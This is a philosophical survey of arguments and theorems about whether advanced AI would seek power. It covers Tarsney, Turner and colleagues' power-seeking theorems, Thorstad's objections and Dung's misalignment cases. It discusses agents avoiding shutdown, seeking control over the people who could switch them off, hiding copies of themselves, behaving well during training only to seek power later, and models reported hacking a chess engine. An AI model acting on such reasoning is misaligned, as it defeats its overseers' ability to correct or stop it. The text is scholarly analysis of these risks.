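Tarsney uses "lottery" to mean a probability distribution over outcomes. At any point in a decision tree, an agent can bring about a range of lotteries by choosing how to act from then on, and it has more power if this range is wider. This definition doesn't mention what the agent wants. Gallow had objected that if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends without sacrifice, it is trivially useful, just as birthday candles are if getting them requires no sacrifice. Tarsney replies that his results are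 elementary but still informative, partly because they show that an agent may make sacrifices and take risks to gain power.

His random agents satisfy weaker conditions than Sia. Swapping the utilities of any two outcomes leaves the probability of a utility function unchanged, no region of possible utility functions has zero probability, and the agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes. If two options are equally good, it picks one at random. A relation between options is then a convergent goal in one of three senses, depending on how a random agent chooses between two options that it ranks:

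- Weak: the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked option.
- Strict: it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked option.
- Absolute: it chooses the higher-ranked option with probability 1.

Tarsney defines four ways for one option to give more power than another.

| Relation | What the more powerful option offers | Strongest sense in which it is convergent |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Every lottery the other offers, and more | Strict |
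| Interiority | The same, with room to improve on them in every direction | Absolute |
| Permuted inclusion | More lotteries, once we relabel the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | The same, with room to improve in every direction | Strict |

A choice between two free holiday tickets illustrates how inclusion works. One ticket is to Rome, and the other lets the traveller choose between Rome and Paris. A random traveller has a 50% chance of preferring Paris, in which case she takes the flexible ticket. If she prefers Rome, both tickets are equally good to her and she tosses a coin. She therefore has a 75% chance of taking the flexible ticket (ignoring the chance that she likes both cities equally).

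Interiority gives a stronger result. Suppose one option sends her to Rome, Paris or London with equal probability, while another lets her choose one city and raise its chance to 40%. Whatever her favourite is, she prefers the second option unless she is indifferent between all three cities. Money and computing power resemble the second option if they make an agent better at achieving any goal, though Tarsney admits that this is heavily idealised. An agent will also accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to gain such an advantage.

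The two permuted relations disregard which outcomes an agent can affect, which widens the definition but weakens the prediction. Suppose a traveller has two options. The first gives her a 1/2 chance of Rome, 1/3 of Paris and 1/6 of London. The second lets her choose between a lottery with a 1/3 chance of Rome and 1/2 of Paris and a lottery with a 1/6 chance of Rome and 2/3 of Paris, each with a 1/6 chance of London. If we swap the labels "Rome" and "Paris", the first option becomes one of the lotteries in the second, so the second gives more power by permuted inclusion. But she takes the first option if she prefers Rome to Paris and the second if she prefers Paris. She is as likely to choose one as the other.

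Using these definitions, Tarsney defends some of the goals that Gallow rejects. A dead agent can't act, so death leaves it with a single lottery. If it could get the same lottery by staying alive and doing nothing, survival offers everything that death does and more. Free information can't reduce an agent's options either, because the agent can always ignore it.

Tarsney and Gallow disagree less than they seem to, and much of their disagreement comes from how they describe outcomes. Tarsney counts Rome as the same outcome whichever ticket the traveller uses. Gallow would distinguish Rome with the flexible ticket from Rome with the fixed one, since the traveller might care about the ticket itself. The flexible ticket then offers two of the three possible outcomes, so she takes it two thirds of the time instead of three quarters. Both philosophers find a bias towards options. Gallow stresses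 that real choices often combine options with danger, as in Russian roulette, while Tarsney starts with cases in which the extra options have no downside. Tarsney concedes that such cases are rare, because almost every real choice closes off some possibilities.

### Easy and hard to please

Tarsney proves that no measure of power can score every position so that random agents usually choose the position with the higher score. Suppose an agent faces ten possible outcomes and has to choose between two kinds of influence. It can eliminate any one outcome and leave the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of any one outcome to 25% and leave the others at about 8% each.

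An agent that is easy to please might value nine outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0. If it eliminates the bad outcome, it gets an expected utility of 1, compared with about 0.92 if it boosts a good one. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. It gets 0.25 by boosting its favourite, but only about 0.11 by eliminating one of the others. Which kind of influence a random agent will probably choose depends on which kind of agent is more common, and ignorance of its goals doesn't settle that. (Gallow's second condition excludes a population made up mostly of easily pleased agents. Tarsney doesn't think ignorance justifies this restriction.)

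We can rank two options by power without knowing an agent's goals when they stand in one of Tarsney's relations, but many pairs of real options don't. For example, a large budget and a seat on a government committee would give a system different kinds of influence, so we would need to know something about its goals to predict which it would choose.

The situation changes when an agent could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No expected utility maximiser can do better than this, because absolute power lets it choose its favourite outcome. Nearly absolute power is almost as attractive, since small changes in the available lotteries make only small changes in expected utility. An agent with a good chance of getting it will therefore be tempted to try, unless its present prospects are already very good or the attempt would require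 it to give up a great deal.

Tarsney therefore expects the thesis to predict most about systems with superhuman abilities and a good chance of near-absolute power. It may predict little in a world more like ours, where even the most powerful people have rivals and gaining power can mean giving up a quiet private life. Dung's fourth premise is about systems that could come close to absolute power. But Dung's argument requires that these systems try to disempower humanity, and an agent can have absolute power in Tarsney's sense without taking power from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that each has absolute power over it, because any of them could get whatever toppings they asked for. But when agents want different things and refuse to give way, one can have absolute power only if the others lack the power to stop it from getting what it wants.

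### Robust plans and control of resources

Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, doubt that the kind of power every planner wants is the kind humans should fear. They distinguish three kinds:

- Resource control power is control over things that matter to humanity, including money, raw materials and other people's decisions.
- Goal robust power is being well placed to achieve a particular goal even if circumstances change.
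- Goal agnostic power is being well placed to achieve many different goals, as judged by an observer who doesn't know which goal the agent has.

Levinstein and Rushing argue that any agent with a distant goal generally has reason to seek goal robust power. If two people are taking a bus to the airport and only one has money for a taxi, she has more of this power because she can still get there if the bus breaks down. A chess player seeks the same kind of power in the opening when she tries to control the centre of the board before she knows how she will win.

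But which plans are robust depends on the agent's goal and abilities. A mathematician who wants to prove theorems will cross the street for ten million dollars, but she may not be willing to spend much of her life getting rich. The US presidency brings enormous control over resources, yet it would hinder someone who wants to play professional baseball. An AI that wants to calculate π will need computers, but it might get them more reliably from an economy that keeps inventing and repairing them than by seizing every chip factory.

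Levinstein and Rushing conclude that we should be agnostic about dangerous power-seeking until we know an AI's goal and how the AI could robustly achieve it. Their personal estimate, which they don't derive from anything, is a 25% chance that an advanced general AI would seek power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

Their example of the economy can support either side. An economy is a robust source of computers only while the people who run it are willing to keep supplying the AI. If they might cut it off, its plan has a weak point that it can fix by gaining control over them. Levinstein and Rushing accept that takeover could be among the best plans available to an AI that saw humans as a real threat to its survival or needed large amounts of a material that humans also need. The longer an AI's goal takes to achieve, the more chances people have to interfere, so robust plans and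 plans to gain control probably differ least for systems with very long-term goals.

### Random desires and trained systems

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini object to Gallow's negative results because he treats an AI's desires as a random draw. Gallow can reply that he assumes randomness only for the sake of argument. If someone appeals to the vast space of possible minds to argue that AIs would seek power, it is fair to ask what a random mind would do. But his results don't reassure anyone who thinks that training favours ambitious, long-term goals.

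The objection weakens many of the positive results in the same way. In the traveller example, if 90% of trained agents prefer Rome to Paris, 10% take the flexible ticket because they want to see Paris and half of the others take it by chance, so the total falls from 75% to 55%. If the flexible ticket costs slightly more, the 90% who prefer Rome choose the fixed one. Gallow's case for desire preservation is equally vulnerable. If training made an AI want to accept its developers' corrections, the outcome in which it lets them change its desires would no longer have the same chance as the others of being its favourite. Tarsney accepts this limitation and says he has given no argument that the goals of actual AI systems will be close to random.

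Interiority is the main exception. If one option improves on another in every direction, every expected utility maximiser that isn't completely indifferent prefers it, regardless of how the agent got its ranking of outcomes. The appeal of absolute power doesn't depend on a random draw either. Training could still undermine both results by making a system care about the means it uses, for example by giving it a strong aversion to taking power. Tarsney allows for this but answers that if we know nothing about an agent, an aversion to seeking power is no more likely than an attraction to it. This answer again relies on ignorance, whereas developers who deliberately train a system to leave people in charge have at least some reason to expect the aversion, although they may not succeed in producing it.

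## Power-seeking theorems and Thorstad's objections

Gallow and Tarsney study agents with random desires that make a handful of choices. Computer scientists had already asked a similar question about agents that collect rewards over many steps. Their results, called power-seeking theorems, are meant to show that agents with most goals, in some sense of "most", favour options that give them more power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known ones in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, a preprint that later authors usually date to 2021, when it appeared at a machine learning conference.

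Some researchers expected intelligent machines to seek power, and others replied that this expectation came from imagining machines as people. Turner and colleagues hoped to clarify this dispute. They argue that power-seeking can result from the structure of an agent's environment, even if the agent has no human-like instincts.

### States, rewards and power

Their agent lives in what mathematicians call a Markov decision process. There is a finite number of states, and at each step the agent takes an action that determines the next state, or at least its probabilities. A reward function R assigns a number to each state. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, so an agent that passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on gets a total of

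R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

If γ is 0.9, a reward of 10 that is two steps away adds 8.1 to this total. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected total. V*_R(s, γ) is the expected total for an agent that starts in s and follows an optimal policy for R.

Turner and colleagues adopt the view that power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. They treat each reward function as a goal and average over a probability distribution D of reward functions:

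POWER_D(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*_R(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over reward functions drawn from D. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and can't change that reward. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If an agent receives the same reward r at every later step, those rewards add up to γr/(1 − γ), and multiplying by the factor gives r.

Suppose that under D, each state's reward is independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. An agent that can never leave its present state has a power of 1/2, the average reward of a single state. If it can choose which of two states to stay in permanently, its power is 2/3, the average of the higher of the two rewards. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

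One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power. This definition doesn't involve other people. For example, an agent seeks power in this sense when it chooses a room with two exits over a room with one.

The definition also assumes that the agent can find the best policy, however hard that is. Turner and colleagues point out that some policy picks the winning lottery ticket, though nobody would say you have the power to win the lottery. In an appendix, they therefore define a second version of power that depends on the best policy the agent knows about.

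### What "most" means

A state's power depends on D. If D assigns probability 1 to the agent being rewarded only for being shut down, the shutdown state has the most power. So Turner and colleagues look for claims that hold for most ways of assigning the rewards.

They take a distribution of reward functions and permute it, which means that they reassign the same rewards to different states. All the versions they can produce in this way form its orbit. They then write X ≥most Y if, for every D,

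(number of versions of D with X > Y) ≥ (number of versions of D with X < Y)

They compare this to a vote in which each version of D has one vote and X wins or ties. (Thorstad's formula has a strict inequality here, which would make the theorems false whenever there is a tie, but his explanation in words is correct.) D can also put all its probability on a single reward function, in which case the vote is among the permutations of that function.

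Turner and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that weighting every version equally is an assumption, and that we might expect designers to specify some versions more often than others.

### The two main results

Turner and colleagues compare what an agent can do from different states. For each policy, they list how much discounted time the agent spends in each state. F(s) is the set of lists available from s. F(s) contains a copy of F(s′) if swapping the names of some pairs of states turns every list in F(s′) into a list in F(s). Roughly, this means the agent can do the same kinds of things from s as from s′, and perhaps more.

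With slight simplifications, the two main results are:

1. States with more options tend to have more power. If F(s) contains a copy of F(s′), then POWER(s, γ) ≥most POWER(s′, γ).
2. Keeping options open tends to be optimal. Suppose that what the agent can do after action a contains a copy of what it can do after action a′, and that it can reach the states in question only by taking one of these actions now. Then P(s, a, γ) ≥most P(s, a′, γ), where P(s, a, γ) is the probability that a is optimal in s.

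Both results hold for every discount rate. In the proofs, swapping the rewards of the matching states turns any reward function that makes a′ better than a into one that makes a better than a′. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so at least as many reward functions make a better as make a′ better.

The two results are separate because an action that leads to more power isn't always more likely to be optimal. In one small environment that Turner and colleagues describe, one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. When rewards are drawn at random, the second action is optimal twice as often as the first, because the first is usually a detour.

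They admit that few environments have the symmetry these results require, so they prove a further result about agents that maximise their long-run average reward, the case where γ equals 1. For most reward functions, such agents don't end up staying in any one particular state forever. Shutdown is usually a single state with no way out in these models, so the agents tend to avoid it. In Pac-Man, for example, running into a ghost leads to one "game over" state, while staying alive leaves thousands of others within reach. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's own score.

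Tarsney, whose definition of power is close to theirs, remarks that Bostrom's thesis covers a wide range of agents' goals and environments, so results that make substantial assumptions about either can give it only limited support.

### A robot with three places to go

A robot in a corridor gives a small example of the counting. It can shut down, go into the kitchen or go into the hall, and its choice is permanent. The three end states have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, so there are six possible assignments.

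| Shutdown | Kitchen | Hall | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shutdown |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Kitchen |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Kitchen |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Hall |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Hall |

Four of the six assignments favour avoiding shutdown, and any three different numbers would give the same result. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) make the same count in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* for a Pac-Man who can run into a ghost, eat a cherry or eat an apple.

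The kitchen has a higher reward than shutdown in three assignments and a lower one in the other three, and the same is true of the other room. Shutdown is best in a minority of assignments only because there are two rooms and one way to shut down. With nine rooms, it would be best in only a tenth of the assignments.

The hall does equally badly by this count, since the robot does better to end up somewhere else under four of the six assignments. Turner and colleagues accept this. In their example, a robot that maximises average reward tends not to stay forever in any particular spot, although it may well pass through it. Shutdown differs because the robot can't leave, so it must never enter if it is to avoid staying there.

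They warn, based on results like these, that an agent that maximises its average reward would generally stop its designers from deactivating it for misbehaving, if it could. They also conjecture that if γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. They don't claim to have proved this, and they say that nobody yet understands formally when power-seeking in their sense disempowers others.

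### Avoiding shutdown without taking over

Thorstad calls his first objection premise shifting. He holds that the argument for catastrophe needs Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many kinds of agents would pursue things such as power far enough to disempower humanity. But Turner and colleagues' results are about avoiding shutdown. Thorstad thinks they most naturally support the claim that an agent will probably resist shutdown if its goals would lead to humanity's disempowerment. This claim would be a good answer to someone who says we could switch off a dangerous AI, so it supports Carlsmith's fifth premise, that the problem will grow until humanity has lost its power. But it assumes that the agent already has dangerous goals.

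Thorstad considers two ways to fill the gap. Perhaps an agent that wants to keep its options open will take as many resources as it can, partly so that humans can't use them to limit its options. He replies with Gallow's point that getting rid of humans might leave an agent with fewer choices. He adds that an agent could value its options, as people do, without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe.

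In Turner and colleagues' sense, an agent has power if it is well placed to achieve its goals, whatever these are. Their use of the word "power" therefore doesn't by itself show that agents will seek power in a dangerous way. Someone who wants to save the whales seeks power in this sense when she buys a boat. Turner and colleagues themselves suggest that an agent crossing a room will tend not to break a vase, as a designer would want, because breaking it would permanently reduce the agent's options.

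The best reply is that Thorstad describes the results too narrowly. They cover every kind of reward function, not only those that would lead an agent to disempower humanity. So a robot with only a harmless goal, such as keeping the kitchen tidy, can have a reason to avoid shutdown. The people who could switch it off are then an obstacle, so it could seek control over them. Thorstad agrees that the argument would work if agents saw disempowering humanity as necessary to prevent shutdown.

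But this is seldom the only way to stay switched on. The robot could do its job so well that nobody wants to turn it off, and a computer program might hide a copy of itself. An agent would want control over all of humanity for this reason only if it cared about staying on for a very long time and had no easier way to ensure this. Some agents might fit this description, but we can't use the theorems to identify them. So Thorstad is right that the theorems don't establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, though they could still be one step in a longer argument for it.

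### Dreamland

Thorstad's second objection concerns what he calls threat durability. A problem doesn't pose much of a risk if designers can easily fix it, and he thinks the theorems may describe one that is very easy to fix.

He replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. An agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave, and nothing it does there, such as counting sheep, affects anyone outside. If Dreamland is large enough, the agent's options there contain a copy of its options in either room, so the second main result implies that entering Dreamland tends to be optimal.

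If we replace shutdown in the corridor robot example with four harmless end states and keep the kitchen and the hall, there are six end states and 720 ways to assign six different rewards to them. A harmless state gets the highest reward in 480 of these, so two thirds of the assignments now favour entering Dreamland. Before the change, two thirds favoured avoiding shutdown.

Thorstad thinks this leaves Turner and colleagues with a dilemma. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then developers can solve the problem by teaching AI systems about Dreamland. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would notice that all the states in Dreamland are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer. But if it is right, we can't predict much about what an agent will do from the number of states, and the original argument that agents would avoid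 shutdown also relied on that number.

Accepting the first option wouldn't remove all the danger, because a third of the assignments in the example still favour one of the rooms. With n harmless states, the proportion that favours Dreamland is n/(n + 2), so reaching 99% would take 198 such states. Developers who deployed many systems with independently drawn goals could still expect a few to stay out of Dreamland, and a few could be enough for Carlsmith's fourth premise.

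The second option is more promising for a defender. Most goals people worry about concern the outside world, such as the number of paperclips or how much money a firm has. For a goal like that, it makes no difference which sheep an agent is counting. So assignments that give the states in Dreamland very different rewards don't represent realistic goals, and the defender can leave them out.

Turner and Tadepalli count in a way that would do this. In their analysis of *Montezuma's Revenge*, an adventure game in which the player collects treasure, one kind of reward function assigns a value to each type of item, such as a key or a sword, and adds up the values of the items the player is carrying at the end. They then permute these values instead of the rewards of individual game screens. Adding a thousand empty rooms to the game would not change this count, because empty rooms contain no items.

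This answers Dreamland by assuming that the agent's goals depend on certain features of the world. The assumption is fairly modest, but it supplies part of the argument that the theorem was supposed to supply. The same game shows how much the result depends on which features we choose. The player has five possible first moves. Suppose it will die unless it climbs down the ladder. If we permute the rewards of the moves themselves, four fifths of the assignments favour some other move, and the player dies. If we permute the rewards of the outcomes, most assignments favour climbing down and staying alive. Turner and Tadepalli point out this difference and regard the count over outcomes as the more worrying one. That count also makes more sense for an agent that makes plans, but we know this from thinking about the agent, not from counting.

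### Whether an agent is lucky to have its values

The third objection concerns what Thorstad calls the motivational inertness of involution. An involution here is a permutation that swaps pairs of rewards and leaves the others alone. Suppose our robot has a reward of 10 for shutdown, 5 for the kitchen and 0 for the hall. It will shut down. It would have gone to the kitchen if we had swapped the first two rewards, but that doesn't affect what it does, because it acts on its actual rewards.

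Thorstad therefore thinks the theorems must be about agents we could easily have built instead. The robot prefers to shut down, but on this reading it could easily have ended up with one of the other assignments if its designers had trained it slightly differently, and most of those favour avoiding shutdown. So if we train many such agents, we should expect many of them to avoid shutdown.

Thorstad doubts that an agent could so easily have had other values. He might, for example, have a choice between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping these numbers gives us a man who likes robbing old ladies and hates helping them, but it isn't just luck that Thorstad doesn't have those values. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, 18 of the 24 ways of assigning the four values to the four acts favour a crime. That makes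 the counting look worse, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit a crime.

Thorstad expects the same to be true of a superintelligent AI with a reasonable ability to learn values and reasonably good training data. It would need far less than perfect moral learning to conclude that shutting down was better than disempowering humanity. A defender of the orthogonality thesis will answer that the AI could reach this conclusion without caring about it. But his objection doesn't depend on his optimism about AI. Even if training produces terrible values, the reason may have nothing to do with how many terrible values are possible.

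Turner and colleagues anticipate some of this. They say that without other information, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to encourage power-seeking under their conditions. But they say we do have other information, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage bad power-seeking. This is plausible, but they don't prove it.

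A better reply has to explain which other values an agent could easily have had, and why. Two later papers help with this.

### Training that could have aimed elsewhere

Turner and Tadepalli no longer assume that agents are optimal. They consider any procedure that takes in a setting and produces a choice, such as a training process that turns a reward function into an agent. They call a procedure retargetable from A to B if permuting the setting can change its choice from A to B.

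More exactly, suppose that whenever a setting leads to A, n permutations of it lead to B, and that the resulting settings are all different. Then at least n times as many settings in each orbit lead to B as to A. In the corridor example, n is 2. Each of the two assignments that favour shutdown can be changed into one that favours the kitchen and another that favours the hall, so two assignments favour shutdown and four favour one of the rooms.

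Some procedures aren't retargetable, such as one that always shuts the robot down whatever the rewards. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, isn't retargetable away from the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, because it explores too poorly to get out. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much better, and Turner and Tadepalli expect it to be highly retargetable. They speculate that this is true in general, since people want algorithms that can learn many different tasks.

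This makes it clear that nearby agents are the ones the same training process would have produced if the developers had chosen different rewards. But developers don't choose rewards at random, so Thorstad can still ask how likely they are to choose settings that lead to power-seeking. Developers can also steer a retargetable training process. If changing the rewards can turn a system that accepts shutdown into one that avoids it, changing them may also do the reverse. Fewer settings may produce a system that accepts shutdown, but developers who are looking for those settings don't have to search at random.

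In the 2022 paper, Turner also qualifies his earlier results. In a footnote, he and Tadepalli say they use "reward function" somewhat loosely when they imply that it describes a trained agent's goals. They cite Turner's essay from the same year, *Reward is not the optimization target*, which argues, in line with the warehouse robot example, that a trained system won't necessarily pursue its reward. So even if we know what is optimal for most reward functions, we don't yet know what goals a system trained with one of them will have.

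The 2022 paper also describes three situations in which its results either don't apply or aren't a cause for concern:

- The AI shares human interests. A robot that makes maps for us should try not to get itself deactivated.
- The AI's decisions aren't retargetable.
- They are retargetable only over individual actions, not over final outcomes.

Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that anyone will build misaligned agents that seek power over the world. But they were still worried in 2022, and speculated that changing the rewards in training would change an advanced agent's internal goals, and that sufficiently advanced training on most reward functions would therefore produce agents that seek power. Thorstad replied in his 2024 working paper that this speculation goes well beyond what they proved and needs its own argument.

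### Goals that fit the training

Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues' model leaves out both training and the learning of values. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to add training. They ask which goals an agent could have learned, given how it behaved in training, and how many of these would lead it to avoid shutdown in a new situation.

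Krakovna and Kramar illustrate the problem with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent was trained to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. When researchers later moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit everything it had done in training. Krakovna and Kramar use the term "training-compatible goal set" for all the reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal.

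Their argument for shutdown avoidance goes as follows:

1. Rewards in states the agent never visited in training make no difference to how it behaved in training. So if we permute these rewards, the new goal is still compatible with the training.
2. The agent now enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. If it carries on, it can reach n states that it can return to again and again.
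3. If a goal favours shutting down, we can swap the reward of the shutdown state with the reward of any one of these n states, and the new goal favours carrying on.
4. So for each compatible goal that favours shutdown, there are at least n that don't, and the proportion that favours avoiding shutdown is at least n/(n + 1).

If n is 9, the proportion is at least 90%. It can rise as the discount rate approaches 1, because more of the reachable states qualify.

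Krakovna and Kramar give the best reply to Thorstad's third objection, because they permute only what the training left open. The alternative agents would have passed exactly the same training, rather than being the products of strange upbringings, so the developers couldn't have told them apart by their behaviour in it. In Thorstad's example, most people have learned not to rob old ladies, so this method doesn't allow swapping those two values.

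They assume that the agent's goal is drawn uniformly from the compatible set, which treats everything the training left open as random. They list this among the simplifications that others should examine, and CoinRun suggests that it is wrong. If the agent had received random rewards for all the states in the new levels, it should have behaved erratically. Instead it ran competently to the end, because it had learned a simple pattern and applied it elsewhere. Similarly, someone who has learned not to rob people but has never come across blackmail will probably disapprove of blackmail too. Agents can extend the wrong pattern, as the CoinRun agent did, but we can only know which pattern they will extend by studying how they learn.

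Two other assumptions favour avoiding shutdown. The first is that the agent never visited the shutdown state in training and can't get from the new situation to any state it did visit. The theorem therefore doesn't cover systems that developers regularly shut down during training and reward for cooperating. The second is that shutdown gives its reward only once, while other states can give theirs repeatedly. With a discount rate of 0.9, the reward of a state the agent can stay in counts about ten times, so shutdown needs about ten times that reward to be equally attractive. In Turner and colleagues' model, shutdown has no such disadvantage because the agent keeps collecting the shutdown state's reward forever.

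The conclusion is also still about shutdown, so Thorstad's first objection applies to this theorem too.

Defenders might do better to argue that training favours power-seeking goals for a specific reason. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contains such an argument. A system with a broad misaligned goal might see that its supervisors penalise bad behaviour and therefore behave well during training. It would then earn high reward, and the training algorithm would strengthen the goal that led it to behave well. Once the system noticed that training was over, it could seek power more openly. If this is right, the power-seeking step doesn't depend on how many possible goals favour power. But the argument starts with a system that already has a misaligned goal, so defenders still need to explain where that goal comes from.

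### From five challenges to three

In his 2024 working paper, Thorstad raised five challenges to power-seeking theorems. Two appear under the same names in the 2026 paper, and much of the material from the other three appears elsewhere in it.

| Challenge in 2024 | Complaint | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Premise shifting | The theorems support a different claim from the one the argument needs | Kept |
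| Wise fool | Agents are clever enough to disempower humanity but simple enough for a basic reinforcement learning model | No longer a separate objection |
| Designer neutrality | The theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design AI | Largely absorbed into motivational inertness |
| Threat durability | Designers could fix the problem easily | Kept, with Dreamland as its example |
| Amorality | The agents lack moral understanding or motivation | The old lady now illustrates motivational inertness |

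The changes make Thorstad's case clearer. In 2024, he used Dreamland to illustrate both designer neutrality and threat durability, and he asked in two separate challenges why we should expect an agent to have one set of values rather than another. The wise fool problem was also the easiest to answer. A simple model of an agent's choices needn't imply that the agent's thinking is simple. An economist can describe a chess grandmaster's shopping with a few equations, for example. Turner and Tadepalli's results also cover many procedures besides maximising reward.

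The shorter paper also leaves out Thorstad's discussion of an older theorem, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published in 2015. They imagine a universe divided into regions. At each step, an agent chooses what to do in each region and how to divide its resources among the regions, to maximise their total value over time. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, it will take resources from there whenever it can gain by doing so. If it does care, it will still take them when it can gain more elsewhere than the most it could lose from changes to the region. For example, if the state of the Earth can make a difference of at most 5 units to the agent, and it could use the Earth's resources to gain 8 units elsewhere, every optimal strategy takes something from the Earth.

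This is essentially the comparison between w, the disvalue an agent places on disempowering humans, and what it would gain by doing so. Thorstad thinks the result is plausible but not very surprising. He compares an agent that doesn't care about humanity to himself, since he grinds coffee beans every morning with no concern for their welfare. The result also doesn't show that taking resources from a region would disempower the people who live there.

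Thorstad mainly objects that Benson-Tilsen and Soares give no reason to expect the agent to care so little about the region where humans live. In their model, each region has a weight, and Thorstad says designers could easily make the human region's weight large. The agent would then move resources towards humans instead of away from them. But this would be easy only if designers could set the weight directly. Developers of neural-network systems have to instil concern for people through training, and they can't simply look up afterwards how much of it the system has.

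## Present-day misalignment as evidence for the step

Existing systems provide some evidence about how well training produces the goals developers want. In *Current cases of AI misalignment and their implications for future risks*, Dung (2023) used two of them, ChatGPT as it was in January 2023 and a game-playing program that OpenAI described in 2016, to argue that more capable AI will be harder to align. Both examples are now out of date, but Dung was looking for general features of misalignment, so his conclusions may still apply to newer systems.

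### A chatbot and a boat race

Dung borrows an undemanding notion of a goal from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a goal if attributing the goal to it helps people predict, understand or control what it does. Usually this means the system steers towards some state in many different situations, even when something gets in the way. A chess program can have the goal of capturing your queen in this sense, whether or not it really wants anything.

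His first case is ChatGPT. OpenAI trained the underlying model to predict text and then used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank the model's answers and an algorithm makes the model more likely to give the kinds they ranked higher. OpenAI instructed the raters to prefer accurate and inoffensive answers. But ChatGPT once insisted that 47 is larger than 64, and users could get racist remarks or instructions for a Molotov cocktail by asking it to pretend.

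The second case is a program that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The program's reward was its score, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for getting closer to the finish. The program found a place where it could score more by going in circles than by racing, though it repeatedly crashed into another boat and a wall. This is an example of reward misspecification, because the developers rewarded behaviour they didn't want.

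Dung doesn't think a lack of ability explains the failure in either case. Racing is easier than finding the precise loop that maximises the score, and a less capable program might have missed the loop and finished the race. With language models, a small change in the wording of a request often leads to a much better answer, which suggests that the model already had the necessary ability.

These reasons are convincing about the boat but less so about ChatGPT's arithmetic, since a system that puts 47 above 64 may just be bad at comparing numbers. Dung concedes in a note that one can't always separate misalignment from lack of ability. The offensive answers are a better example, because ChatGPT was able to write inoffensive ones.

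Dung thinks ChatGPT was misaligned to some degree because its goal was probably a blend of predicting text and getting good ratings, whereas OpenAI wanted helpful, honest and harmless text. One could object that ChatGPT was doing what OpenAI trained it to do, which was to please the raters. Dung answers that OpenAI used the ratings only as a means to get the text it wanted. ChatGPT would have been more misaligned if it had tried to get bad ratings.

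### What the cases suggest about more capable AI

Dung draws five lessons from the two cases, though he allows that others might suggest different ones. Misalignment is hard to predict and sometimes hard to detect. It is hard to remedy, as OpenAI's efforts with ChatGPT showed. It can arise under several training methods, it tends to make a system less useful, and machine learning produces some degree of it by default.

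He has some hope about more capable systems, for two reasons. If misaligned systems are less useful and more dangerous, companies have less reason to deploy them. A more capable model might also generalise better from human feedback, which would correct some of ChatGPT's faults.

He also worries that if a system is better at science than we are, we may be unable to tell whether its papers contain discoveries or plausible fabrications. He adds that many real aims are hard to measure. An army, for example, wants to win a war while respecting human rights and sparing civilians, but whoever trains a system for this will probably have to reward a rough substitute. A more capable system will be better at finding the gaps between the substitute and the real aim.

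Later models provide some support for this last prediction. Transformer's *Misaligned AI is no longer just theory*, an article on research from around 2025, reports that when leading models were told to beat a stronger chess program, they hacked into it to make it lose. Unlike the boat, which exploited the scoring rules of its game, these models tampered with their opponent.

But none of this shows that misaligned systems will seek power. Dung calls the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses the basic reasons for fearing disempowerment, but says he will not evaluate them. So his cases support the third premise of his later argument, that someone will build misaligned AI, but don't directly support the fourth, that such an AI will try to disempower humanity. His notion of a goal makes them even weaker evidence for the fourth. The boat program had a goal in his sense, but it had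 no representation of computers or people, so it couldn't have pursued power over them as a means to that goal.

The last part of Dung's paper does rely on instrumental convergence, a thesis he does not evaluate. He argues that a very capable misaligned system would have an incentive to resist correction. He also expects such systems to understand what they are, how they were trained and what their designers want. This situational awareness would help them hide their aims. These dangers would make misalignment far worse than anything ChatGPT did.

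### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

Training can fail even when developers reward exactly what they want. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys, in an environment with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to an environment with many keys and few chests, it kept collecting keys it couldn't use. This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent in a new situation pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

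In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini attribute the mistake to training, which tends to reward reliable means to a goal as well as the goal itself. An agent may therefore come to want the means for their own sake, as the shopkeeper's system might come to value cash. They worry that an agent could come to want power in the same way.

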